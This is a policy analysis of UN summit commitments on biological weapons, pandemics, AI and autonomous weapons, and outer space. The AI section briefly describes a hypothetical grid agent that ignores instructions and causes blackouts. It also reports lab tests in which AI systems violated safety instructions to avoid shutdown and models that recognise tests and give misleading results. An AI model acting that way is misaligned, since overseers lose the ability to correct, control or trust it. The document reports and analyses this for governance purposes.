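The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Members are supposed to exchange annual reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but many do not submit them and nobody checks their accuracy. The treaty's support unit in Geneva had three staff until 2022, when governments agreed to add a fourth, while the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 500.

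The Soviet Union took advantage of this weakness. It helped draft the Convention, then secretly employed tens of thousands of people in the largest biological weapons programme in history. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

Governments spent six years negotiating a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have introduced declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspections would fail to catch a determined cheat and would expose military and commercial secrets. Supporters replied that even imperfect inspections would make cheating riskier and more expensive, and would let honest governments clear their names.

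The American argument about detection is strong, since a small covert programme would be easy to hide. But events in 2022 supported the argument that inspections could clear a falsely accused country. Russia accused the United States of running a biological weapons programme in Ukraine and asked the Security Council to set up an inquiry. Only Russia and China voted for it, while three members voted against and ten abstained. Western governments called the accusation baseless, but the Convention had no inspection procedure that could have settled the matter.

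### Clause (d) and the mandate of 2022

Later that year, the Convention's ninth review conference agreed to set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. A spokesman for Guterres called the outcome "a glimmer of hope" in a United Nations statement. Action 26(d) of the Pact closely follows the mandate the conference gave the group.

| | Working group's mandate, December 2022 | Action 26(d), September 2024 |
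|---|---|---|
| Task | "Identify, examine and develop specific and effective measures" | "Identify, examine and develop effective measures" |
| Binding rules | "Including possible legally-binding measures" | The same |
| Aim | Strengthen and institutionalize the Convention "in all its aspects" | Strengthen and institutionalize "international norms and instruments" against biological weapons |
| Product | Recommendations to the Convention's members | None specified |
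| Timing | Preferably by the end of 2025, and before the next review conference | None specified |

The Pact adds very little to this mandate. It covers instruments besides the Convention, such as the Geneva Protocol, and involves the few UN members that had not joined the Convention by the time of the summit, including Israel and Egypt. Heads of state and government also endorsed it, whereas disarmament diplomats had agreed the mandate. But the Pact leaves out the word "specific", the deadline and the duty to produce recommendations, and it does not mention verification, which the working group has to discuss.

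Both texts use the word "possible", which allows governments that want a binding protocol to keep asking for one and those that oppose it to keep refusing.

National leaders' support made no visible difference to the talks. In December 2024, less than three months after the summit, the working group failed to agree on proposals for two new bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to help members develop peaceful uses of biology. It then missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025.

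### The working group in 2026

The group held its ninth session in August 2026, after which five days of negotiation remained. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), the chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, repeatedly reminded delegations how little time was left. Delegations made the most progress on the science body, including how often it would report and how it would inform review conferences.

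Governments remain divided over transfers of biological materials, technology and expertise. Some want easier access for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep their right to block exports that could help someone make a weapon. Better drafting is unlikely to resolve the dispute, because the Biological Weapons Convention supports both positions. It bans members from helping anyone acquire biological weapons but also commits them to the fullest possible exchange for peaceful purposes.

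The group's recommendations cover seven areas, one of which is compliance and verification. They will go to the tenth review conference in 2027, which would have to approve them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubted in September that the group had made enough progress to finish on time.

The remaining session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video message, Guterres said that the Convention still had no permanent body to assess science, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance. The working group's proposals could fill the first two gaps fairly soon if governments accept them, but verification is much further away. In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system, but he gave few details.

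Guterres also warned that biological weapons could unleash "a catastrophe from which the world never recovers", as quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026). His warning comes close to the researchers' definition of an existential risk, which depends on permanent loss. Nuclear war was the only specific danger that governments called existential in the Pact.

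### Pandemics in the summit texts

The Pact, the Compact and the Declaration do not contain the words "pandemic", "epidemic" or "World Health Organization". They also do not mention COVID-19 or the international emergency that WHO declared over mpox, a disease related to smallpox, on 14 August 2024, five weeks before the summit.

Governments did make some commitments on health, including promoting universal health coverage (Action 6(b)) and vaccinations for young people (Action 34(b)). In paragraph 23 of the Declaration, the most relevant to pandemics, they pledge "strengthened and resilient health systems" and fair access to medicines and vaccines. Such a system would help a country cope better with an outbreak, but the paragraph contains nothing on detecting a new disease, sharing samples or paying for an emergency response.

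Two provisions are more relevant to pandemics, though neither mentions disease. In the Compact, governments promise open data systems for early warning and crisis response, and link this promise to the UN's development goal on health. In Action 54, they protect the role of specialized agencies "mandated to respond to emergencies", which include WHO. Any procedure the Secretary-General proposes for global shocks would therefore have to leave the medical response to a pandemic with WHO.

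The largest cut to material on pandemics came before Action 54's definition was finished. Guterres's 2023 brief included pandemics and the release of a biological agent among its examples of future shocks, but governments did not adopt that list. The Pact also had no separate action on health, and none of the 58 action titles in the United Nations draft of July 2024 mentioned it.

Health groups had asked for much more. In its *Analysis of the Zero Draft Rev.1 of the Pact for the Future* (2024), the Health ImPACT Coalition, which represents over 300 organisations, complained in May that health was absent or under-represented and called for a separate chapter on it in each of the three texts. It also wanted more investment in public health systems that could identify and respond to new threats. But none of its eleven main recommendations mentioned pandemics by name, and most concerned rights,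 funding and access to ordinary care.

Governments also changed what the drafts said about ordinary health care. The May draft only expressed concern about slow progress on universal health coverage. By July, the draft presented coverage as a way to reduce poverty, and in the adopted text governments promise to promote it directly.

Governments had a good reason to leave the details of pandemic policy to WHO. They had been negotiating a pandemic treaty there since early 2022 and had missed their May 2024 deadline, and new wording from New York could have reopened arguments in Geneva. But this does not explain why they said nothing on the subject in the Pact. They encouraged unfinished talks on plastic pollution and on a UN tax convention, and could have added a similar sentence on pandemics without settling any disputed points.

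### Levels of emergency under the Health Regulations

On 1 June 2024, while negotiations on the Pact continued, WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations. The amendments, which took effect on 19 September 2025, added a level of emergency above the existing one.

A government that detects an unusual health event must first assess it. If the event might become an international emergency, the government has 24 hours to notify WHO. The Director-General can then declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting a committee of experts. An event qualifies if it is extraordinary, puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response.

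The new higher level is a "pandemic emergency". It applies to an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that also meets four conditions:

- it has spread widely to and within several countries, or there is a high risk that it will
- it has overwhelmed health systems there, or there is a high risk that it will
- it has caused substantial social or economic disruption, or there is a high risk that it will
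- it needs rapid, fair and stronger international action, involving the whole of government and the whole of society

The change removes a source of confusion from 2020. WHO declared an emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January, but many governments reacted strongly only after the Director-General called it a pandemic on 11 March. That word had no legal meaning in the Regulations at the time.

These conditions resemble the Pact's definition of a complex global shock but are more useful in a crisis, because the phrase "high risk" allows a declaration before most of the damage occurs and the Regulations specify who makes it. Action 54 has neither feature, although governments had accepted both nearly four months before they adopted it.

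A declaration at either level does not let WHO close borders or order vaccinations. The Director-General can issue only recommendations, which governments may ignore. The amendments do not bind countries that rejected them. The United States rejected them in July 2025 and left WHO the following January.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as the first of its kind and legally binding, but it will bind only governments that ratify it. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries supported it, none opposed it and 11 abstained. The United States had already left the talks.

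Under the Agreement, governments would have to plan for pandemics, watch for diseases that pass from animals to people, and strengthen their health systems. They would also support vaccine production in more regions and create a supply network for medical products. The Agreement addresses the hoarding of vaccines during COVID-19 more directly than any provision of the Pact. Like the Regulations, it gives WHO no power to impose lockdowns or vaccination on a country.

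The central bargain in the WHO Pandemic Agreement is the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing system. A country that finds a dangerous new pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data with laboratories and databases in the system. Participating manufacturers would use them to develop vaccines, tests and treatments. In a pandemic emergency, these companies would make about 20 per cent of their production available to WHO as they produced it, donating at least half of that share and selling the rest at affordable prices.

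Poorer countries often detect new diseases but have had to wait for the vaccines that companies develop from their samples. Wealthier countries and their companies need those samples early. Both sides could gain from an exchange, but each fears that the other will take what it wants and give little in return.

Governments left the detailed rules to an annex due by May 2026, but they missed that deadline. In June, leaders in Geneva and Brasília urged other governments to finish what the world had started (WHO, *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations*, 2026).

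The talks resumed from 14 to 18 September, shortly before a General Assembly meeting on pandemics, according to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026). Delegations could not agree on what countries must do when they detect a pathogen, which laboratories and databases should take part, or whom the system's advisory group should report to. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that they also disagreed about which pathogens to include.

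The draft definition covers any pathogen that could spread continuously among people and cause a pandemic emergency. It has no condition on origin, so it would apparently include engineered pathogens. Delegations were still discussing whether to add a list of examples and whether to exclude influenza, for which WHO has had a separate sharing system since 2011. Some delegates told Ramakrishnan there was no reason to rush such basic decisions.

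In early November, France's global health ambassador, Anne-Claire Amprou, who had helped lead the negotiations on the Agreement itself, joined the leadership of the talks (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The November round also ended without a final text. Governments now aim to complete the annex for the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, in May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

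This delay keeps the whole Agreement from taking effect, because governments cannot sign it until they have adopted the annex, and it also needs 60 ratifications. As of early December 2026, it therefore binds nobody. If a pandemic began now, WHO could declare a pandemic emergency under the amended Regulations, but the Agreement would not oblige any company to supply vaccines.

The annex also raises a problem that Action 26(c) might have helped with. Negotiators at WHO want pathogens and genetic data to move quickly between countries, while some members of the Biological Weapons Convention want to restrict transfers that could be misused. A system that gave researchers fast access to a new virus could also help someone trying to recreate it. Governments promised in clause (c) to improve coordination on biological risks but did not ask the two groups of negotiators to work together.

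The summit texts had no traceable effect on any of these outcomes. The working group's mandate and the amended Regulations came before the Pact. Only the Pandemic Agreement came after it, and WHO's members had started the process that led to it in December 2021. The General Assembly cannot give orders to WHO, which has its own governing body, but it could have called on governments to finish the treaty, as it had in a separate declaration on pandemics in 2023. That declaration also provided for the meeting held in 2026.

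## Artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons

Action 26 of the Pact covers biological risks of every origin in a single clause, but governments split artificial intelligence (AI) between two texts. Action 27 covers autonomous weapons and other military uses of AI, while the Global Digital Compact applies only to "the non-military domain".

### One technology in two texts

Keeping autonomous weapons out of the Compact matched how diplomats already divided the work. Arms control experts in Geneva had discussed these weapons for a decade, while the Compact grew out of talks in New York on internet access, data and human rights. The separation probably also made the Compact easier to accept, because military powers did not have to discuss their weapons programmes in a forum open to companies and campaigners.

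The same AI model can help a hospital write software and an air force choose targets. On 24 November 2026, Guterres told the Security Council that the line between civilian and military uses was blurring, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Suppose a company with no military customers sells an AI agent, a system that can plan and act with little supervision, to run electricity networks. The agent starts ignoring its instructions and cuts off power in a dozen countries for weeks. The Global Digital Compact covers non-military AI, so before the blackout the UN's scientific panel on AI could warn about the danger and governments could discuss it. But the Compact has no procedure for reporting such an incident or responding to it.

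Action 27 fits the consequences better. In its opening paragraph, governments recognize that rapid technological change poses risks to international peace and security, without limiting this to military technology. However, its heading refers only to risks from "misuse", and nobody misused the agent in this case. Its specific commitments on AI concern weapons and military applications. Once it began, the blackout might count as a complex global shock under Action 54, in which governments only ask the Secretary-General to consider how to improve the UN's response.

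In Action 23(b) of the Pact, governments promise to address the misuse of new technologies for terrorist purposes, but no provision deals specifically with accidents or with a civilian AI system that its operators can no longer control.

### The commitment on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A drone might search an area for vehicles of a certain shape and destroy any it finds. Critics worry that such weapons will mistake civilians for fighters and leave nobody clearly responsible. The larger dangers are that a small group could launch thousands of them at once, or that opposing systems could turn a border clash into a war before leaders had time to stop it.

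Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on the subject in 2016. Like the Conference on Disarmament, the group works by consensus.

In July 2023, Guterres called for a treaty by 2026. It would ban autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war, and regulate all others. Action 27(b) of the Pact is much closer to the mandate that the Convention's members gave the expert group that November than to his proposal.

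| | Task | Legal form | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guterres's proposal, July 2023 | Conclude a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates others | Binding | 2026 |
| Expert group's mandate, November 2023 | Formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" | "Without prejudging its nature" | Preferably the end of 2025 |
| Action 27(b), September 2024 | Advance discussions "with the aim to develop an instrument" | "Without prejudging its nature" | None, but "with urgency" |
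| Review conference, November 2026 | Draft an international instrument | To be decided after drafting | 2028 |

The phrase "without prejudging its nature" means the instrument could be a treaty or a voluntary code. In the Pact, governments went slightly further than the mandate by aiming for an instrument instead of elements of one, but they left out the deadline.

They also agreed to work "through" the expert group, which helped governments that wanted to keep the talks in a forum where they had a veto. The campaign Stop Killer Robots responded to the Pact by insisting that the instrument be legally binding and ensure meaningful human control over the use of force.

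States could avoid the veto by working through the General Assembly, which adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2024). Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. The resolution led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, open to countries outside the Convention. The United States did not oppose the 2024 resolution, but in November 2025 it joined Russia in voting against the next one in committee.

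### How the weapons talks ended in 2026

The expert group made progress. Its chair kept a "rolling text", a draft that changed during the talks. The UN General Assembly's later resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, called the draft "a significant milestone". Like Guterres's proposal, the draft combined a ban on some weapons with rules for others.

At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the Convention's members had to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments that supported or were open to negotiating one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and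 Russia argued that existing law was enough. Mills also lists Israel among the opponents (*UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, 2026).

After five days and a night of negotiation, the conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and governments will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward". Human Rights Watch called the outcome "disappointing", according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), and the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

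The talks failed by Guterres's standard, since his deadline will pass without a treaty or even an agreement to negotiate one. But they roughly met the Pact's standard, because Action 27(b) required little. The group must now draft an instrument whose nature is still open, which is what governments said they wanted in that clause.

Russia is right that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, and governments recognize this in Action 27(b). Commanders must distinguish civilians from fighters whatever weapon they use. But these laws do not specify how much a person must know about a target before a machine attacks it, or whether that person must be able to call off the attack. A new instrument could settle both questions.

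Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the Convention. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks within it had failed to produce a ban. Those treaties made the weapons less acceptable, but the United States, Russia and China never joined them. Five European countries near Russia have since left the landmine treaty because they fear an invasion. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same difficulty, and an army could also turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one by changing its software.

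### Military AI and the Secretary-General's reports

In Action 27(d), governments promise to "continue to assess" the risks and opportunities of military AI throughout its life cycle. This covers much more than weapons, since armed forces also use AI to analyse intelligence, plan operations and defend computer networks. Governments do not say which body will do this or when it should report results.

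The UN General Assembly repeated this wording in resolution 79/239 of December 2024, its first on military AI, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A year later the Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges in Geneva. The clause may have helped supporters of these talks, but so far it has led only to more discussion. Governments still have not agreed on UN rules for AI in nuclear command systems, for example. Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that using AI this way was "a recipe for catastrophe" and that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons.

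In Action 27(e), governments ask the Secretary-General to keep reporting on developments in science and technology that affect international security. He had done so since 2018, so the clause creates no new task. Its scope is useful, though, because it is not limited to military technology. A Secretary-General could use the report to warn governments about a dangerous civilian AI system, which makes the clause the closest thing in Action 27 to a link with the Compact.

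Action 27(c) concerns digital divides and would fit better in the Compact. The remaining clause, (a), is about weapons in space.

### Extreme risk and unequal access in the Compact

The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* refers in its introduction to "new risks for humanity", the broadest statement on technological risk in the three summit texts. The phrase could easily cover an AI system that escaped human control. In the next sentence, however, governments promise to identify risks and ensure human oversight "in ways that advance sustainable development" and human rights.

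Objective 5, on AI, has the same emphasis. The last four of its fourteen paragraphs deal entirely with helping developing countries build, use or pay for AI, while none deals entirely with severe risks. Governments refer to the risks of AI for "sustainable development and the well-being and rights of individuals", a phrase that could cover any number of deaths but does not suggest a very large one. They also promise to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, but the rest of that sentence is about languages and cultural diversity.

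Most governments have good reason to care about access to AI computing power and expertise. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China has another 15 per cent, according to estimates cited by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Countries without computing power or expertise cannot test the most advanced models and have to trust the companies that make them. Wider access to skills and testing equipment would therefore also help with safety.

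Wider access to the models themselves can have the opposite effect. In objective 5, governments encourage partnerships that increase access to open AI models, which anyone can download and alter. Such models let developing countries adapt AI to their own languages and needs, but users can also remove the safeguards. A government worried about AI-assisted biological weapons might want to keep the most capable models closed, but the Compact offers no guidance on which models should stay closed.

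Paragraph 55(d) is the most relevant to loss of control because in it governments promise to promote "robust human oversight of artificial intelligence systems", though they set no standard for that oversight. The Compact relies on the two bodies in paragraph 56, a scientific panel and a global dialogue, for concrete results.

### The scientific panel

In the Compact, governments committed to establishing an independent panel with "balanced geographic representation" to assess the impact, risks and opportunities of AI. They left the details to later negotiations. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, under which the Secretary-General nominates 40 experts and the Assembly appoints them for three years.

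Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance* reported that more than 2,600 people applied. The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany, and serve in a personal capacity. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the best-known researchers on AI risk, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

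The panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but cannot tell governments how to deal with it. It cannot order a company to hand over information, inspect a model or delay a release. Military AI is also outside its remit. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a draft from the negotiations, stated that the panel and the dialogue "do not refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes".

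The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after three months' work. The report is far more direct about extreme risk than the Compact is. The panel wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It cited laboratory tests in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also warned that leading systems are getting better at recognizing tests and producing misleading results, which could make a dangerous model look safe.

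Four of the report's eight main findings still concern unequal access, covering who builds AI, who benefits from it and what countries need to use it well. But the panel assesses access and catastrophic risk together, whereas governments wrote mostly about access in the Compact.

The report also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who wait for clear evidence of a danger may get it too late to prevent the harm. This is a strong argument for acting on uncertain evidence, but the panel cannot recommend a particular precaution. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

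Specialists already knew much of this. Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, which began after a 2023 summit in Britain and covers many of the same dangers. The UN panel mainly adds legitimacy, because the General Assembly chose its members from every region. A government that distrusts Western research on AI safety would find it harder to dismiss a report with Chinese, Russian and Iranian co-authors.

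That legitimacy depends partly on trust in the panel's independence. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. This does not show that donors influenced the findings, which are unflattering to developers, but stable funding from the UN's regular budget would make the suspicion easier to answer.

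### The global dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil-society groups. In the Compact, governments agreed to hold it "in the margins" of existing UN conferences, which kept costs low but left little time for the meeting. Its co-chairs write a summary, and governments do not negotiate a binding text.

The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his priorities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The agenda included human oversight of AI and unequal access to it. Participants called for a move "from abstract ethics to concrete implementation", according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), but they did not adopt a safety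 standard or agree to test any model.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's next annual report is due before the second session, which will be held in New York in May 2027. The panel also promises shorter briefs on fast-moving issues, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. These may be more useful than the annual report, since a model can go from testing to worldwide use in a few months.

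### New institutions without power over developers

The AI panel and dialogue are the clearest new institutions to come out of the summit. Governments committed to create them, and both were at work within 22 months, while the UN still has no published procedure for global shocks. Every country can take part in the dialogue, including the many that have no seat in smaller groups of AI powers.

Supporters can also point to the UN's climate panel, which also advises without prescribing policy. Its first report, in 1990, helped lead to a climate treaty two years later. However, governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, which makes the conclusions harder for them to disown. The AI panel's members control their own text, so they can work faster, but no government has to accept what they write. AI researchers also need a developer to give them access to an unreleased model,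 while climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without permission from oil companies.

Critics therefore have a good case that advice is not enough. *The Secretary-General This Moment Demands* (Ryan, 2026), a policy brief for the candidates to succeed Guterres, calls the absence of an adequate international framework a "governance emergency". Ryan wants the next Secretary-General to press governments to turn recommendations into binding norms, and expects resistance from those with the most to lose.

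The Compact's demands on companies are weak. Governments call on them to develop accountability frameworks and commit to "auditable public reports", but this call is in the section on online safety and there is no penalty for ignoring it. Companies may also endorse the Compact voluntarily. A developer that ignored the call and did not endorse the Compact could still release a model that the panel considered dangerous.

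The panel's dependence on information that developers choose to share is a more serious weakness than its lack of penalties, since no scientific panel at the UN can impose them. Even without binding rules, governments that host the main developers could require them to give the panel test results and reports of dangerous incidents. The panel could then warn other countries about risks they could not discover themselves.

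### The call for a framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, in the last weeks of his term, Guterres urged governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible, independent oversight. He was speaking at the end of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), he suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight.

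The next day he told the Security Council that accountability must reach the companies that build AI, as it does in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. The framework would address the risks of the most advanced systems directly, which goes well beyond the Compact, where governments agreed in 2024 only to assess and discuss those risks.

The Bridgetown summit showed how closely safety and access are tied in UN diplomacy. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, reported that participants wanted an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. In the summit's call to action, they also urged governments and companies to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. A framework that only imposed restrictions on developing countries would be unlikely to win their support.

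The United States is the largest obstacle. In September 2025 an American official told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only two votes against appointing the scientific panel, which 117 countries supported. If the United States objects even to a panel that can only give advice, it is unlikely to accept independent oversight of its companies.

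China has been more favourable to a UN role, and in 2025 it proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI, with headquarters in Shanghai. Even if it supports global governance in principle, it might still not let foreign inspectors test Chinese models. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the United States and China as moving further apart. Russia had already dissociated itself from the consensus on the Compact. As of early December 2026, none of the three countries appears to have endorsed Guterres's deadline.

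Their rivalry also explains why he wants a global agreement. According to Global Issues, he argued in September that voluntary pauses in AI development would not work if only a few countries took part. A company or government that slowed down alone would risk losing its lead to one that kept going. Common rules could reduce that risk, provided each side could check that the other was following them.

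One year is very little time for this. Governments took almost 17 months after the summit just to appoint the panel. They could begin at the dialogue in May 2027 or the review of the Compact later that year, but Guterres's call does not oblige them to negotiate. He will have been out of office for nearly eleven months by his deadline.

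## Weapons, debris and traffic in outer space

Governments address outer space in two parts of the Pact, much as they address AI in two texts. Action 27(a) covers an arms race in space, and Action 56 covers peaceful uses, including debris and traffic.

Weapons, debris and traffic need different remedies. Governments could limit space weapons by treaty, whether the weapons are in orbit or on the ground, like missiles that can hit satellites. Debris is the useless material people have left in orbit, from dead satellites to flakes of paint, and it is dangerous even without hostile intent. Traffic coordination helps working satellites avoid debris and one another, mostly through shared data and agreed rules on who moves. Each problem can make the others worse. For example, a single weapons test can create thousands of fragments that other operators must avoid for decades.

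### How a debris cascade works

Satellites in low orbit travel at more than seven kilometres a second, and objects on crossing paths typically collide at about ten. At that speed, an aluminium ball one centimetre wide has as much energy as a 1.5-tonne car at 35 kilometres an hour, enough to disable most satellites. A larger object can shatter a satellite into thousands of fragments, any of which may later destroy something else. NASA scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais warned in 1978 that collisions could eventually create debris faster than it disappears.

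Doubling the number of objects at a similar altitude roughly quadruples the expected collisions, because it roughly quadruples the number of pairs that might collide. There are about 500,000 such pairs among 1,000 objects and about 2 million among 2,000.

Objects in higher orbits stay up longer, because there is less air to slow them until they fall and burn up. Falling usually takes no more than a few years from 400 kilometres but a century or more from 800. When the United States destroyed one of its own satellites at about 250 kilometres in 2008, the tracked debris fell within two years. China destroyed one of its own at about 850 kilometres in 2007, creating more than 3,000 trackable pieces, most of which will stay up for decades.

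The European Space Agency (ESA) reported in 2025 that surveillance networks were tracking about 40,000 objects in orbit, of which about 11,000 were working satellites. It estimated that more than 1.2 million pieces of debris were larger than a centimetre, most of them too small to track. Companies have launched several thousand more satellites since then. ESA concluded that debris would keep increasing even if all launches stopped. A cascade of collisions may therefore have begun at the most crowded altitudes, but it would develop over decades, which leaves time to remove some of the largest debris.

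### Which services depend on satellites

| Orbit | Main services | Exposure to a debris cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Low, up to 2,000 km | Satellite internet, images of the Earth, much weather data | High at crowded heights |
| Medium, around 20,000 km | Navigation and precise time, including GPS | Low |
| Geostationary, about 36,000 km | Television, weather images, military communications, missile warning | Low |

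Navigation satellites guide ships and aircraft, and phone networks, banks and electricity grids use their signals to keep exact time. The consultancy London Economics estimated in 2023 that a week without them would cost Britain about £7.6 billion. Satellites that observe the Earth also help farmers and rescue teams, as Project Ploughshares' *How Summit of the Future 2024 dealt with outer space governance* (2024) points out.

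A war or a severe solar storm might stop GPS, but a debris cascade in low orbit would not. Losing the satellites that detect missile launches would be most dangerous, because if they failed during a crisis, a nuclear power might conclude that an attack had begun. Neither Action 27(a) nor Action 56 mentions these satellites.

### What the Outer Space Treaty forbids and leaves open

More than 110 states, including all the major space powers, have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article IV bans them from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on celestial bodies. It also bans them from building military bases or testing any weapons on the Moon. No state can claim territory in space, and each is responsible for what its companies do there.

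The treaty does not ban conventional weapons in orbit, ground-based weapons aimed at satellites, or nuclear missiles that only pass through space on their way to a target. It also does not provide for inspections of objects in orbit, limit debris, or set rules on which satellite should give way. In October 2026, PBS News' *Some nations have deployed space weapons. Here's what issues are worrying experts* reported that experts wanted the treaty updated.

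In early 2024, American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which Russia denied. That April, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban on nuclear weapons in space, arguing that the text should cover all weapons there. A nuclear explosion in space could disable many countries' satellites at once. An American test in 1962 damaged about a third of the satellites then in low orbit.

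The treaty also makes clearing debris harder. A state keeps jurisdiction over everything it has launched, including dead satellites, so others need its consent to remove them. Some governments would be reluctant to agree because a craft that can pull down a dead satellite can also pull down a working one.

### Two actions that promise less than earlier proposals

Guterres had proposed new rules on weapons and traffic in *Our Common Agenda*, in a passage reprinted by UNOOSA, the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs. He expanded on these proposals in a 2023 UN policy brief.

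| Text | Weapons | Traffic and debris |
|---|---|---|
| *Our Common Agenda*, 2021 | New instruments to prevent the weaponization of space | "A global regime to coordinate space traffic" |
| Policy brief, 2023 | Agree on norms, then negotiate a treaty | One regime for sustainability, or separate frameworks for traffic, debris and resources |
| Rev.2, July 2024 | Discussions aimed at possible political commitments and binding instruments, with verification | "Establish new frameworks" |
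| Adopted Pact, September 2024 | "Further measures and appropriate international negotiations" | "Discuss the establishment of new frameworks" |

Governments took the main wording of Action 27(a) from the 1978 Final Document on disarmament, which had called for the same "further measures" and "appropriate international negotiations". They replaced "discussions" in the United Nations draft of July with the stronger "negotiations", but removed the draft's references to binding instruments and verification. The clause commits governments to talks and unspecified measures, which is much less than the "clear commitment to prevent an arms race in space" that the United Nations summary describes.

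In Action 56, governments write that growing activity in space and reliance on space systems "demand urgent action". But clause (a) commits them only to "discuss" establishing new frameworks for space traffic, debris and resources, so they can comply without agreeing on anything. The July draft would have committed them to establish the frameworks. They also reaffirm the importance of full compliance with the Outer Space Treaty, which already binds its parties.

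In clause (b), governments invite companies, civil society and others to contribute to talks on safety in space, "where appropriate and applicable". In the July draft, the condition was only "where appropriate", but the invitation was merely to "inform" the talks. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, regrets that the Pact omits the zero draft's call for "inclusive, pragmatic, and future-proof" decisions. Companies matter particularly here because SpaceX operates more than half of all working satellites. The adopted text leaves out the July draft's mention of the private sector's growing role.

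### The dispute over weapons and behaviour

Governments disagree about what an agreement on space weapons should restrict. Russia and China want a treaty that bans placing weapons in space and using force against satellites, and first proposed a text in 2008. The United States and its allies object that the text lacks verification and would still let countries build and keep ground-based missiles that can destroy satellites. They prefer to begin with rules on behaviour, such as a ban on destructive tests.

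Behaviour in space is easier to check than the purpose of a satellite. Many satellites can be both useful and threatening, since one that approaches another to refuel it could also damage it. But a missile test that shatters a satellite leaves debris that other countries can track. A ban on such tests would still not stop a country from building or deploying the weapon.

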